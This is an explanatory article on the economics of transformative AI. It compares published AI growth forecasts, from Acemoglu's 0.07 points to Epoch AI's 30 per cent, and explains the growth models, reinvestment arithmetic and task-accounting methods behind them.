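# Growth-rate forecasts and bottleneck objections in the economics of transformative AI

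## What do economists and AI forecasters disagree about?

The economics of transformative AI is the study of what would happen to output, wages and investment if artificial intelligence changed the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Much of the literature is about how fast the economy would then grow. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for more than a century. Some forecasters, many of them at AI companies or research groups that follow AI closely, think that advanced AI could raise growth to 10, 20 or 30 per cent a year. Many economists expect a far smaller change, though some of their best-known objections do not specify a growth rate.

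Writers also disagree about how much growth the word "transformative" implies. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that the growth economist Charles Jones calls AI likely the most transformative technology of the modern era but expects it to add only modestly to growth in the medium term. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, used the term only for AI that makes world output grow by roughly 20 to 30 per cent a year, according to her colleague Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021).

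### The range of published figures

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) compiled forecasts, made from 2023 onwards, of how much AI will add to yearly growth. Most of the economists' forecasts are between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points a year over about a decade. The only forecast from people who build AI systems or study them full time is 30 percentage points a year, from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. In an earlier post, Cunningham (2025) complained that most academic forecasters assume AI will not become more capable.

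Views differ within each camp. Among economists, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek put AI's addition to growth at 2.8 percentage points, while Korinek and Suh (2024) reach 18 in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. Among AI forecasters, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he expects growth to continue at about 2 per cent, which puts AI's addition near zero.

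The figures in the collection measure different things. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year, and gross world product (GWP) is the total for the whole world. The growth rate is the yearly percentage increase in either total, after inflation. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Economists estimate growth in total factor productivity (TFP) by subtracting the contributions of extra labour and extra capital (machines, buildings, software) from output growth, and they credit the remainder mostly to better technology and organisation.

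The lowest figures on Cunningham's list come from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania) and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries). Economists at Goldman Sachs and at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, give higher figures, and Epoch AI gives the highest.

| Forecast | Points a year, as listed | What the figure measures |
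|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | US TFP, over ten years |
| Penn Wharton | 0.15 | US productivity and GDP, average to 2035 |
| OECD (2024) | 0.25–0.6 | US TFP, over ten years |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | Labour productivity, over the ten years after wide adoption |
| BIS | 2.5 | GDP, over ten years |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 | Productivity, a one-time gain and a lasting one added together |
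| Korinek and Suh | 18 | Total growth of output, given full automation within 20 years |
| Epoch AI | 30 | Total growth of GWP by 2035, under the model's default settings |

Some of the spread comes from the choice of measure. The OECD expresses the same estimate as 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP and as 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity. The second range is higher because better technology also attracts investment, and the extra capital raises output per worker further. The BIS economists started from the same 1.5 points of productivity as Goldman Sachs and found that GDP would be almost 30 per cent higher after a decade, which is the source of the 2.5 figure. The two largest figures, Korinek and Suh's 18 and Epoch AI's 30, are total growth rates rather than additions to growth, so comparing them with the rest requires subtracting two or three points of ordinary growth.

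A peak growth rate can also be mistaken for an average. Cunningham lists growth of 18 per cent a year for Korinek and Suh, but the earlier post described the same paper as having GDP triple over 15 years, which takes only 7.6 per cent a year. The two descriptions are consistent if the economy grows at 18 per cent only near full automation and more slowly before then.

Published comparisons mix up these units. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026), which covers the same range of 0.1 to 30 points, reports a "25-fold difference" between Acemoglu and Korinek. That ratio compares Korinek's 18 per cent a year with Acemoglu's 0.71 per cent, which is a ten-year total. With both figures annualised, the ratio is about 250. No change of units turns half a point into 20, so the gap between the camps remains, but differences of a point or so within the list may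 be differences of definition.

### What the rates mean after ten years

Growth compounds, so each year's increase builds on the increases before it. After *t* years at an annual growth rate *g*, output is (1 + *g*)^*t* times its starting value. The doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Output after 10 years (start = 1) | Output after 25 years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
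| 2% | 1.22 | 1.64 | 35 years |
| 5% | 1.63 | 3.4 | 14 years |
| 10% | 2.6 | 10.8 | 7.3 years |
| 18% | 5.2 | 63 | 4.2 years |
| 30% | 13.8 | about 700 | 2.6 years |

An economist who adds one percentage point to a baseline of 2 per cent annual growth is forecasting an economy about 10 per cent larger after ten years than it would otherwise be. That is a great deal of money, but daily life would look much as it does now. With 30 per cent annual growth, the economy after ten years would be more than eleven times the size it would have reached at 2 per cent. Even a forecast of 10 per cent annual growth is contentious. On Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040*, one speaker expected economists to call the forecasters insane for going on record with it.

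Growth at the rate in the bottom row is usually called explosive growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines it as growth of gross world product above 30 per cent a year, ten times the average of about 3 per cent since 1900. He illustrates that speed with the electrification of Britain and the United States, which ran from about 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* uses a similar threshold, about ten times the growth rates common in today's richest and most technically advanced economies. Sources differ less on the multiple than on the percentage. In a 2023 debate published as *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy and the research scientist Tamay Besiroglu also used ten times the past century's rate, sustained for at least a decade, but Clancy started from the 2 per cent growth rate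 of US income per person, which gave him a threshold of 20 per cent.

Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and China grew at double-digit rates while they were catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere. No frontier economy has grown at close to 30 per cent a year.

### Level effects and growth effects

A level effect raises output once, after which growth returns to its old rate, while a growth effect is a lasting rise in the rate itself. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek calculated both in 2023, and Cunningham reproduces their steps. They began with the Congressional Budget Office's projection of 1.5 per cent productivity growth a year, or 33 per cent over twenty years. They assumed that generative AI makes cognitive workers 30 per cent more productive. Cognitive work accounts for about 60 per cent of the value the economy produces, so output rises by 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 per cent.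 This level effect would lift the twenty-year gain from 33 to about 57 per cent. They also assumed that AI would add one percentage point to annual growth, reasoning that more productive researchers innovate faster. With both effects, output nearly doubles in twenty years.

A one-time gain and a permanent rise in growth are hard to tell apart over a short period. If the 18 per cent arrives evenly across ten years, it adds about 1.7 points to growth in each of them, and data from that decade alone could not show whether the rise was permanent. The difference would appear in year eleven, when the boost from a one-time gain would end. Most of the economists' forecasts in the collection stop at about ten years, so "1.5 points a year" in such a forecast may describe either a temporary or a permanent rise in growth.

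### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A conditional forecast estimates what would follow if some event happened. An unconditional forecast averages over everything the forecaster thinks might happen, including that the event never comes. Korinek and Suh's 18 per cent is conditional because their baseline scenario assumes full automation of work within 20 years, the slow end of a range that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023 for the arrival of human-level AI. The economists who answer the Survey of Professional Forecasters give unconditional forecasts. *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (Kishor 2026) reports that their median forecast for productivity growth over ten years rose from 1.3 per cent in 2023 to 1.8 per cent in early 2026.

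*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting, and the general public. The median respondent in every group, including the AI companies' employees, forecast US growth of about 2.5 per cent a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically project 2.0 per cent for the medium run and 1.7 per cent for the long run. When respondents were asked to assume extremely rapid AI progress by 2030, their forecast for growth by 2050 was 3.5 per cent, according to the researchers' summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Economists gave that scenario a 14 per cent chance, according to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute.

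The distinction matters because an average growth forecast does not reveal what a forecaster thinks AI would do. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid AI progress a 14 per cent chance and expects growth of 3.5 per cent if it happens and 2.3 per cent if it does not. Her average forecast is about 2.5 per cent. If she raised only her forecast for the rapid case, to 30 per cent growth, her average would rise to about 6 per cent, a rate she expects in neither case.

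Clancy and Besiroglu avoided the problem by both assuming AI that can do most or all of the tasks people now do. Given such AI, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 per cent and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 per cent. Besiroglu separately estimated about an 80 per cent chance that such AI will arrive this century. Multiplying his two estimates gives an unconditional chance of explosive growth of roughly 50 per cent.

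### Two ways of arguing

Much of the debate is between forecasts of how fast growth could become and arguments about what would limit it. Davidson argued that growth could reach 30 per cent a year. He gave explosive growth this century a probability of at least 10 per cent, but did not call it the likely outcome. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University who reviewed Davidson's report at Open Philanthropy's request, wrote of the world's amazing technologies that "the better they get, the more we are left struggling" with whatever they do not do. He gave the example of farming. Machines made it enormously productive, food became cheap, and agriculture shrank from about half of GDP to a couple of per cent, so further progress in harvesting corn now barely raises GDP.

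The error in a forecast growth rate can be measured. Jones's sentence gives only a direction and a reason, so by itself it is compatible with growth of 2.5 per cent or 12 per cent. He was open about this, saying "without picking numbers" that he found 30 per cent very unlikely. He did not rule out machines speeding up growth, and later told Understanding AI, for its article *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, that robots able to match people in body and mind could bring really rapid growth.

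Forecasters tend to give growth rates and economists tend to describe mechanisms, but there are exceptions. Clancy, an economist, gave a probability. Charles Jones, who has written with Benjamin Jones on AI and growth, has published full growth paths with Christopher Tonetti, and the paths differ widely. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) cites their figure of output 4 per cent higher by 2040, while in their fastest scenario growth rises to 13 per cent a year by the same date. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor 2026) predicts even faster growth, of at least 30 per cent a year.

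Karpathy argued to Patel much as a sceptical economist would. He had looked for computers and the iPhone in the GDP statistics and could not find them, because each spread so slowly that its effect blended into the same curve. He expects the same of AI. Patel, who was interviewing him, held out for growth of about 20 per cent, arguing that AI able to replace a worker amounts to billions of extra people.

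Some modellers also treat their own numbers with caution. Epoch AI's researchers built the model behind the 30 per cent figure in Cunningham's table for qualitative insight, not precise prediction. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he does not expect US growth to average 30 per cent over the next ten years.

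## How do growth models produce rates of 30 per cent a year?

The highest forecasts come from changing one assumption in ordinary growth models, so that machines can do the work that people do. Economists use these models to explain why growth in rich countries has been so steady. If firms can add labour by building machines, the same equations produce accelerating growth.

### Why growth is steady today

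A common starting point is the production function

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology, which corresponds to TFP. The exponent α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 per cent, and it is now about a third. Because α is below 1, extra capital on its own brings diminishing returns. Doubling the machines while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only 26 per cent. Davidson gives the example of distributing more and more laptops around the world, which helps at first, but eventually there are more laptops than people to use them.

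Doubling capital and labour together doubles output, since the exponents add up to one. Better technology raises output further, because any number of factories can use the same design at once. A second equation describes where technology comes from:

dA/dt = A^φ · R^λ

The left side is the yearly increase in technology, and R is research input, which for now mostly means researchers. The exponent λ measures how well research scales. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the discoveries, for instance because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects the search for more. If φ is below 1, each further 1 per cent improvement takes more research than the last.

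Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, R^λ / A^(1−φ). This rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. When the number of researchers grows at rate n, that happens at

growth of A = λn / (1−φ)

The ratio λ/(1−φ) therefore measures the returns to research. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economists' models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) cite an estimate of about one third. At that ratio, technology grows by 1 per cent a year if the number of researchers grows by 3 per cent a year. Better technology also leads to more capital, which raises growth in income per person to about 1.5 per cent a year. A country can keep raising the share of its people who do research only for a while, so in the long run the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population. Population growth is slowing, so Davidson expects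 economic growth to slow this century too unless advanced AI arrives.

### What changes when machines do the labour

If a machine can do any job that a person can, firms can invest in machine workers as well as in equipment. Labour becomes an accumulable input. Doubling both the equipment and the machine workers doubles output, so the diminishing returns to capital disappear. Let K now stand for equipment and machine workers together. Once people are a small part of the workforce, the production function is approximately

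Y = A · K

where A is the output that a unit of capital produces in a year. If people invest a fraction s of output, and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at

g = s·A − δ

Suppose production is fully automated, a unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, 25 per cent of output is invested and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year. Growth is then 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 7.5 per cent a year. That is several times today's rate and requires neither new ideas nor a growing population. To reach 30 per cent at the same investment rate, capital would have to be 2.8 times as productive, which would take about a century if technology improved by 1 per cent a year and about 21 years if it improved by 5 per cent. Full automation therefore produces 30 per cent growth only if machines are cheap relative to what they produce, or if technology improves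 quickly.

If machines also did the research, R would grow with capital instead of population. With capital growing at 7.5 per cent a year and returns to research of one third, technology growth would move towards 2.5 per cent a year. Better technology makes capital grow faster, and more capital means more research, so growth in this model keeps accelerating. Ideas still get harder to find, but research input grows fast enough to make up for it.

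Trammell and Korinek give a general condition for acceleration when machines do the research. In the notation used here, it is

λ / (1−φ) > 1 − α

where α is the exponent on everything that reinvestment can increase. If production still depends on people as it does today, α is one third and the condition fails, because one third is less than two thirds. If machines do all the production as well, α is 1 and any positive returns to research are enough.

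### A reinvestment example

The growth of a machine workforce is easier to follow with prices attached. Suppose that a system able to do a worker's job costs $50,000 and earns $25,000 a year after upkeep, and that its owners reinvest half of the earnings. Each system then pays for a quarter of a new one every year, so the number of systems grows by 25 per cent a year. In general,

growth rate = share reinvested × yearly earnings ÷ cost

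| Cost of a system earning $25,000 a year | 20% reinvested | 50% reinvested | 80% reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 5% | 12.5% | 20% |
| $50,000 | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| $25,000 | 20% | 50% | 80% |

Owners of the $50,000 system would reach 30 per cent growth by reinvesting 60 per cent of their earnings. If they still reinvested half, the price would have to fall to about $41,700 to reach the same rate. Growth also depends heavily on whether "upkeep" includes replacing old systems. If the systems last five years and the $25,000 does not allow for replacing them, about a fifth of the stock wears out each year and growth is 5 per cent instead of 25.

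Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, made a similar calculation for a whole economy with no technological progress. They found that growth exceeds 30 per cent if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output saved. They estimated that enough hardware to match a human brain costs about $15,000, assuming software as efficient as the brain. At that cost, a saving rate of 20 per cent is enough.

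If a machine workforce grows at 25 per cent a year, the economy takes time to reach the same rate. If machine workers start out producing 1 per cent of output, and the rest of the economy grows at 2 per cent, the machines take about 23 years to produce half of output. Davidson found a similar delay in the growth models he studied. After the invention of robots that can replace any worker, growth could take a few decades to reach 30 per cent, although he expected it to take years rather than decades.

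### The software loop

Some forecasters expect growth to take off through a narrower process, in which AI systems improve AI software without any new chips or factories. Let A now be the efficiency of the software and H a fixed stock of hardware. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research input is A·H. The idea equation becomes

dA/dt = A^(φ+λ) · H^λ

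and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(φ+λ−1). Software progress accelerates only if φ + λ is greater than 1. If the sum is less than 1, progress slows down, because ideas get harder to find faster than the supply of AI researchers grows.

Growth depends heavily on whether φ + λ is slightly below or slightly above 1. If it is 0.8, each doubling of efficiency takes 15 per cent longer than the last. If it is 1.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time, so when the first takes a year, efficiency becomes infinite in under eight years. Economists call this a singularity. Some critics reject the models because infinite output is impossible. Davidson replied that every model applies only within limits, and that some models produce explosive growth without reaching infinity.

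The condition φ + λ > 1 holds exactly when returns to research exceed 1, and that threshold is three times the estimate for the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates above 1 for AI software, but these don't account for other inputs or for help from other fields.

They also consider an economy in which machines do all the research but output still depends on human labour. If returns to research are one third, long-run technology growth rises from a third of the population growth rate to only half of it. The transition could still be fast. They calculate that, with software as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The total computing capacity of Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months.

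Adding AI researchers may not increase discoveries proportionally. If experiments have to be done in sequence, extra researchers can't raise technology growth above a certain limit. Faster innovation can also weaken the incentive to innovate, since each new product has less time to earn profits before a better one replaces it. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone is more likely than automating production to have only a moderate effect on long-run growth, but also more likely to have an extremely large one.

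The software loop and the reinvestment loop can reinforce each other, because a richer economy can fund more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combined the two loops in a simple simulation. Fully automating software research, with only 5 per cent automation elsewhere, led to a singularity within six years in the simulation.

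### High growth rates in economists' models

Economists produced several of these results. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Robin Hanson published a model in 2001 in which growth rises from 4.3 per cent a year to roughly the rate at which computers improve, which he put at 40 per cent. Trammell and Korinek found that full automation of production raises growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, but they did not estimate how likely full automation is.

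Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, the source of the 18 per cent figure in Cunningham's collection, ranks tasks by complexity, meaning how much computation a machine needs to perform them. Capital can do every task below a threshold that rises exponentially. In the business-as-usual scenario, human tasks can be of any complexity, so some always remain for people, and output grows at about the pace of the past century. In two other scenarios, complexity has a maximum, on the reasoning that the human brain has finite computing power. All tasks are automated within 20 years in one and within five in the other. Growth is up to about ten times as fast as under business as usual, and wages collapse as full automation approaches.

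Whether this model predicts growth of 2 per cent or 20 per cent therefore depends mostly on what one assumes about the hardest tasks. An economist who thinks some tasks will always require people can accept all of Korinek and Suh's equations and still forecast ordinary growth.

### What the derivation assumes

The Y = A·K result assumes that machines can fully substitute for people. In many models a weaker condition is enough, often just that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour rises above 1, so that some amount of capital, perhaps a very large amount, can replace any worker. Trammell and Korinek report that the elasticity today is no higher than 1. They also argue that full automation does not depend on robots getting cheaper, because if someone can build a robot that does all work, at whatever cost, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying. Automation that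 leaves out some essential tasks affects growth quite differently.

The derivation also leaves out land, minerals and other inputs that nobody can produce more of. Suppose these inputs have a constant 5 per cent share of income and machines do everything else. Long-run growth is then the growth rate of technology divided by 0.05, so technology growth of 1.5 per cent a year is enough for output growth of 30 per cent. This result depends on the share staying constant. If the economy cannot easily replace a natural resource with something else, the resource's share of income rises as machines multiply, and the resource eventually limits output. Korinek and Suh found in an extension of their model that fixed inputs could lead to stagnation. Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit is unlikely in the foreseeable future. The resource share is below 5 per cent and not clearly rising, and sunlight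 delivers energy to the Earth more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it.

Owners of machines must also be willing to reinvest. If they spent the $25,000 in the example on holidays, the number of systems would not grow. Trammell and Korinek show that, if technology keeps improving, the return on saving rises so quickly that people with ordinary preferences still save enough for growth to accelerate, unless they become much less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer.

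### Has growth accelerated like this before?

In his 2021 report, Davidson looked for the same feedback in history. For most of the past 10,000 years, he argued, more output meant more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. Labour was therefore accumulable, so growth accelerated. In the data he used, gross world product first grew faster than 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3 per cent in 1400 and faster than 3 per cent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. Simply extending the pattern gives growth of 30 per cent a year within a few decades.

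His colleague David Roodman fitted a growth model to this history, and its median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043. Davidson thought that was too early. The model's median growth rate for 2019 was 7.1 per cent, more than twice the actual rate. He attributes the gap to a change in rich countries, where from about 1880 higher incomes led people to have fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra people. With machine workers, extra output would again produce extra workers. Davidson also built his own model, which gives recent data more weight and allows slow growth to persist. Its median date is 2093, though he did not take the precise figure seriously.

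Most papers on very long-run growth instead describe a single jump around the Industrial Revolution, with no steady acceleration before or after it. The ancient figures are too uncertain to show which account is right. In favour of gradual acceleration, Davidson cites Michael Kremer's comparison of five regions that were isolated from one another. Their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE matched their ranking by technology in 1500. That fits the theory, but five regions are a small sample. Against it, growth rose faster during the Industrial Revolution than Roodman's model predicted, which suggests that something besides the feedback contributed.

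Davidson replied that anyone who cites a history of jumps to dismiss explosive growth has to explain why there will not be another jump. This is a fair answer to a confident sceptic, but it gives no reason to expect the next jump soon. The case for fast growth also does not depend on the ancient data, because models designed for the steady growth of the past century also produce fast growth once machines can replace workers.

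His main report puts the probability of explosive growth at 10 per cent at least. He gets this minimum by multiplying a chance of more than 30 per cent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one third that explosive growth follows. An appendix gives his actual estimate, a probability of about 30 per cent that world output per person will grow by more than 30 per cent a year for more than ten years, starting before 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu describe this estimate as conditional on advanced AI, but it already includes the chance that such AI never comes.

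Davidson gave an 80 per cent chance that robots able to replace any worker would tend to cause explosive growth, and a 75 per cent chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would stop it. Given such robots, the chance of explosive growth is therefore about 60 per cent. He put the chance of AI that can do any remote job by 2080 at about 45 per cent, which brings the overall chance of explosive growth to a little under 30 per cent. He wrote that on another day he might have put the overall figure at 15 or 60 per cent. He also said he had done very little research for the bottleneck estimate, though bottlenecks are the subject of many economists' objections.

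## How do economists arrive at gains of about one percentage point a year or less?

The low forecasts in Cunningham's collection also come from explicit calculations. Most of the economists estimate what share of the economy AI can make cheaper and by how much, then multiply the two. Haskel and Corrado, two economists who study productivity, call this method "task accounting". They cite estimates ranging from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year, so the result depends heavily on the inputs.

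### Hulten's theorem

The multiplication comes from a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When one part of the economy becomes slightly cheaper to run, TFP rises by that part's share of GDP times the percentage saving:

rise in TFP = share of GDP × cost saving

Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2 per cent of GDP and new software cuts its cost by 10 per cent. TFP rises by 0.2 per cent, because the economy can now produce the same output with 0.2 per cent fewer resources. Economists don't have to work out where the freed bookkeepers go, because the theorem assumes that they are worth about as much in their next job as in their last. For a small saving, any error in that assumption hardly changes the total.

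### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to the tasks that make up people's jobs. He had circulated a draft in April 2024. The French economists Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, traced his four inputs to their sources:

- Exposed tasks, meaning those that AI could do or greatly speed up, make up 19.9 per cent of GDP. This comes from a study that rated tasks by what language models could do.
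- Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of the exposed tasks. This comes from a study of computer vision in US firms at the costs of the time.
- AI cuts the labour cost of those tasks by 27 per cent. This is the average of a 14 per cent gain in customer service and a 40 per cent gain in professional writing.
- Labour accounts for 57 per cent of the cost of those tasks.

The first two inputs multiply to 4.6 per cent of GDP, and the last two to a total cost saving of 15.4 per cent. TFP therefore rises by 0.046 × 0.154, or 0.71 per cent over ten years, about 0.07 points a year. The abstract of the draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gives 0.71 per cent as an upper limit. Acemoglu later lowered the cost saving to about 14 per cent and the result to 0.66 per cent.

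Other economists sometimes quote the same estimate as 0.1 or 0.12 points a year, because they convert it from TFP to labour productivity.

The second input is the weakest of the four. To use computer vision, a firm often has to buy cameras and train a system for one purpose, whereas it can subscribe to a language model that already works. For the third input, Acemoglu simplifies by treating a gain in productivity as an equal cut in cost. A worker who produces 40 per cent more per hour saves only 29 per cent of the time on each job, so this overstates the saving wherever researchers measured output per hour.

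### Why Aghion and Bunel get ten times as much

Aghion and Bunel used the same formula and changed three of its inputs. The last column of the table shows the result of changing one input at a time, starting from Acemoglu's figures.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 19.9% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 1.5% |
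| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of cost | 57% | 57% | 0.7% |
| **Ten-year TFP gain with all inputs** | **0.7%** | **6.8%** | |

No single change raises the gain much above 0.2 points a year. All the changes together raise it almost tenfold, to 0.68 points a year, and the change in the exposed share accounts for about half of that increase on a logarithmic scale. Even if AI did the labour at no cost in the 4.6 per cent of the economy that Acemoglu expects it to affect, TFP would rise by only 2.6 per cent in ten years. His result is low mainly because that share is so small.

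Aghion and Bunel took the 60 per cent from a study that rated jobs by the abilities they require. They acknowledged that it is a share of tasks, not of GDP, but assumed that the two are similar. Their argument about profitability is stronger. Acemoglu's 23 per cent implies that the cost of using AI will not fall over ten years. Aghion and Bunel combined the computer-vision researchers' calculations for falling costs with an estimate that computing costs fall by 22 per cent a year. At that rate, about half of the exposed tasks become worth automating within a decade. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80 per cent.

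To estimate the saving in labour cost, Aghion and Bunel added a third experiment, in which programmers gained 56 per cent. Acemoglu had left it out because the programming task was so narrowly defined. The values Aghion and Bunel considered plausible give gains of between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year.

Aghion and Bunel made a second estimate from history. In Europe, labour productivity grew by 1.8 per cent a year before the First World War and by 3.1 per cent between 1921 and 1932, when factories were switching to electricity. In the United States, it grew by 1.4 per cent a year before the spread of computers and the internet and by 2.2 per cent from 1996 to 2007. AI will therefore add 1.3 points a year if it resembles electricity, or 0.8 if it resembles computers and the internet. Growth slowed again after both waves, and Aghion and Bunel expect the same after AI has spread through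 the economy, so both of their estimates describe a level effect. The historical comparison assumes that AI is about as important as electricity or computers, which is much of what the two camps disagree about.

### How much of a task must AI be able to do?

*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) presents the Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate. Arnon used the same task ratings as Acemoglu but found that 40 per cent of GDP is exposed, twice Acemoglu's share. Most of the difference comes from one category of tasks.

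The researchers who rated the tasks sorted them into five categories by how much of each task AI could do: none, up to 50 per cent, 50 to 90 per cent, 90 to 99 per cent, or all. They scored the categories 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. According to Arnon, Acemoglu read these scores as percentages, so he treated tasks in the 50 to 90 per cent category as exactly half automatable. He excluded them because he counted only tasks that were more than half automatable. Arnon included them with a weight of 70 per cent.

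Arnon's reading follows the original definitions more closely. Raising the exposed share to 40 per cent doubles Acemoglu's ten-year gain to about 1.4 per cent, still less than 0.15 percentage points a year.

Arnon kept the estimate that 23 per cent of exposed tasks are profitable to automate, so AI affects a little under 10 per cent of GDP at first. He expects that share to reach about 15 per cent over two decades and the average saving in labour cost to rise from 25 to 40 per cent. He also included an adoption curve based on technologies such as the internet and cloud computing. In his projection, AI's contribution to yearly TFP growth rises from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to 0.09 in 2027, peaks at 0.2 in 2032 and falls to about 0.1 by the end of the 2030s. Output is 1.5 per cent higher by 2035 and 3.7 per cent higher by 2075 than it would be without AI.

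Almost all of this is a level effect. Growth stays a little under 0.04 percentage points higher because the sectors that AI helps most, such as software, already improve faster than average, and Arnon expects them to become a larger part of the economy. The Baumol effect, in which slowly improving sectors take a growing share of spending, would reduce growth.

The Congressional Budget Office also expects a small gain. According to the think tank Third Way, the office's February 2026 outlook projects that AI investment and use will make TFP grow 0.1 percentage points a year faster over the next decade.

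### The OECD and Goldman Sachs estimates

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues at the OECD (2025) calculated the gain sector by sector in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*. They estimated that 50 to 80 per cent of tasks are exposed to AI in finance, software and other knowledge-intensive services, compared with about 10 to 30 per cent in farming, mining and construction. They assumed that AI makes exposed tasks 30 per cent more productive. Acemoglu applied his saving only to labour costs, but they applied theirs to capital as well, because a worker who finishes sooner also needs the computer and the office for less time. That change alone would raise Acemoglu's ten-year gain from 0.7 to 1.2 per cent.

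They projected the share of firms that will use AI in their core business by 2034, and used this in place of a profitability figure. Firms whose staff only use AI to draft an occasional email are excluded. Adoption follows the path of electricity in the slow scenario, computers and the internet in the medium one, and mobile phones in the fast one. Projected adoption in the United States ranges from 30 to about 60 per cent of firms.

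Filippucci and colleagues estimate that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain. Italy and Japan would gain 0.2 to 0.8 points, because fewer of their firms adopt AI and knowledge-intensive services make up a smaller share of their economies. The paper cites estimates that information technology added 1 to 1.5 points a year during the American boom of the 1990s, roughly the same as the gain from AI in its fast scenario.

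The top of the range has risen from 0.9 points in *Miracle or Myth* (2024), an earlier estimate by three of the same economists. Acemoglu's 0.07 is a gain in TFP. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (2025), a review of their own and related work, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues put the comparable American gain at about 0.3 to 0.7 points a year.

Goldman Sachs's economists estimated in 2023 that generative AI could do up to a quarter of current work, more than five times Acemoglu's 4.6 per cent. They also assumed that most of the workers it displaces would find other jobs and add to output there. They forecast that it would raise labour productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year, which corresponds to about 1 point of TFP growth. Their ten-year forecast period begins only after wide adoption, so a slow start would postpone the gain without reducing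 it. Acemoglu's ten years began in 2024, so any delay lowers his figure.

Haskel and his co-authors also reached about 1 point a year, without rating any tasks, by projecting AI's contribution from recent trends in spending on software, research and data. MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, gave their central estimate in its announcement of Haskel's 2026 lecture as up to 1 point of labour productivity a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe. The agreement with the OECD's results is some reassurance that the task ratings aren't badly wrong for current tools. But a projection from recent spending also assumes that AI will affect the economy much as earlier software did.

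### Why Acemoglu expects slow progress

Acemoglu thinks even 0.71 per cent may be too high, because the experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context, and there is often no objective measure of success to learn from. A manager who chooses between two job candidates, for example, may never find out whether she chose well. To account for such tasks, he lowered his 2024 estimate to 0.55 per cent over ten years.

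He also expects firms to be slow to adopt AI. Writing in Fortune (2024), he pointed out that very few American companies were using it, and warned that hype could lead companies to waste money on it. He admitted to "a huge degree of uncertainty" and wrote that AI might soon do far more than 4.6 per cent of tasks, or transform science and lead to products that nobody has yet imagined, though he thought neither outcome was likely.

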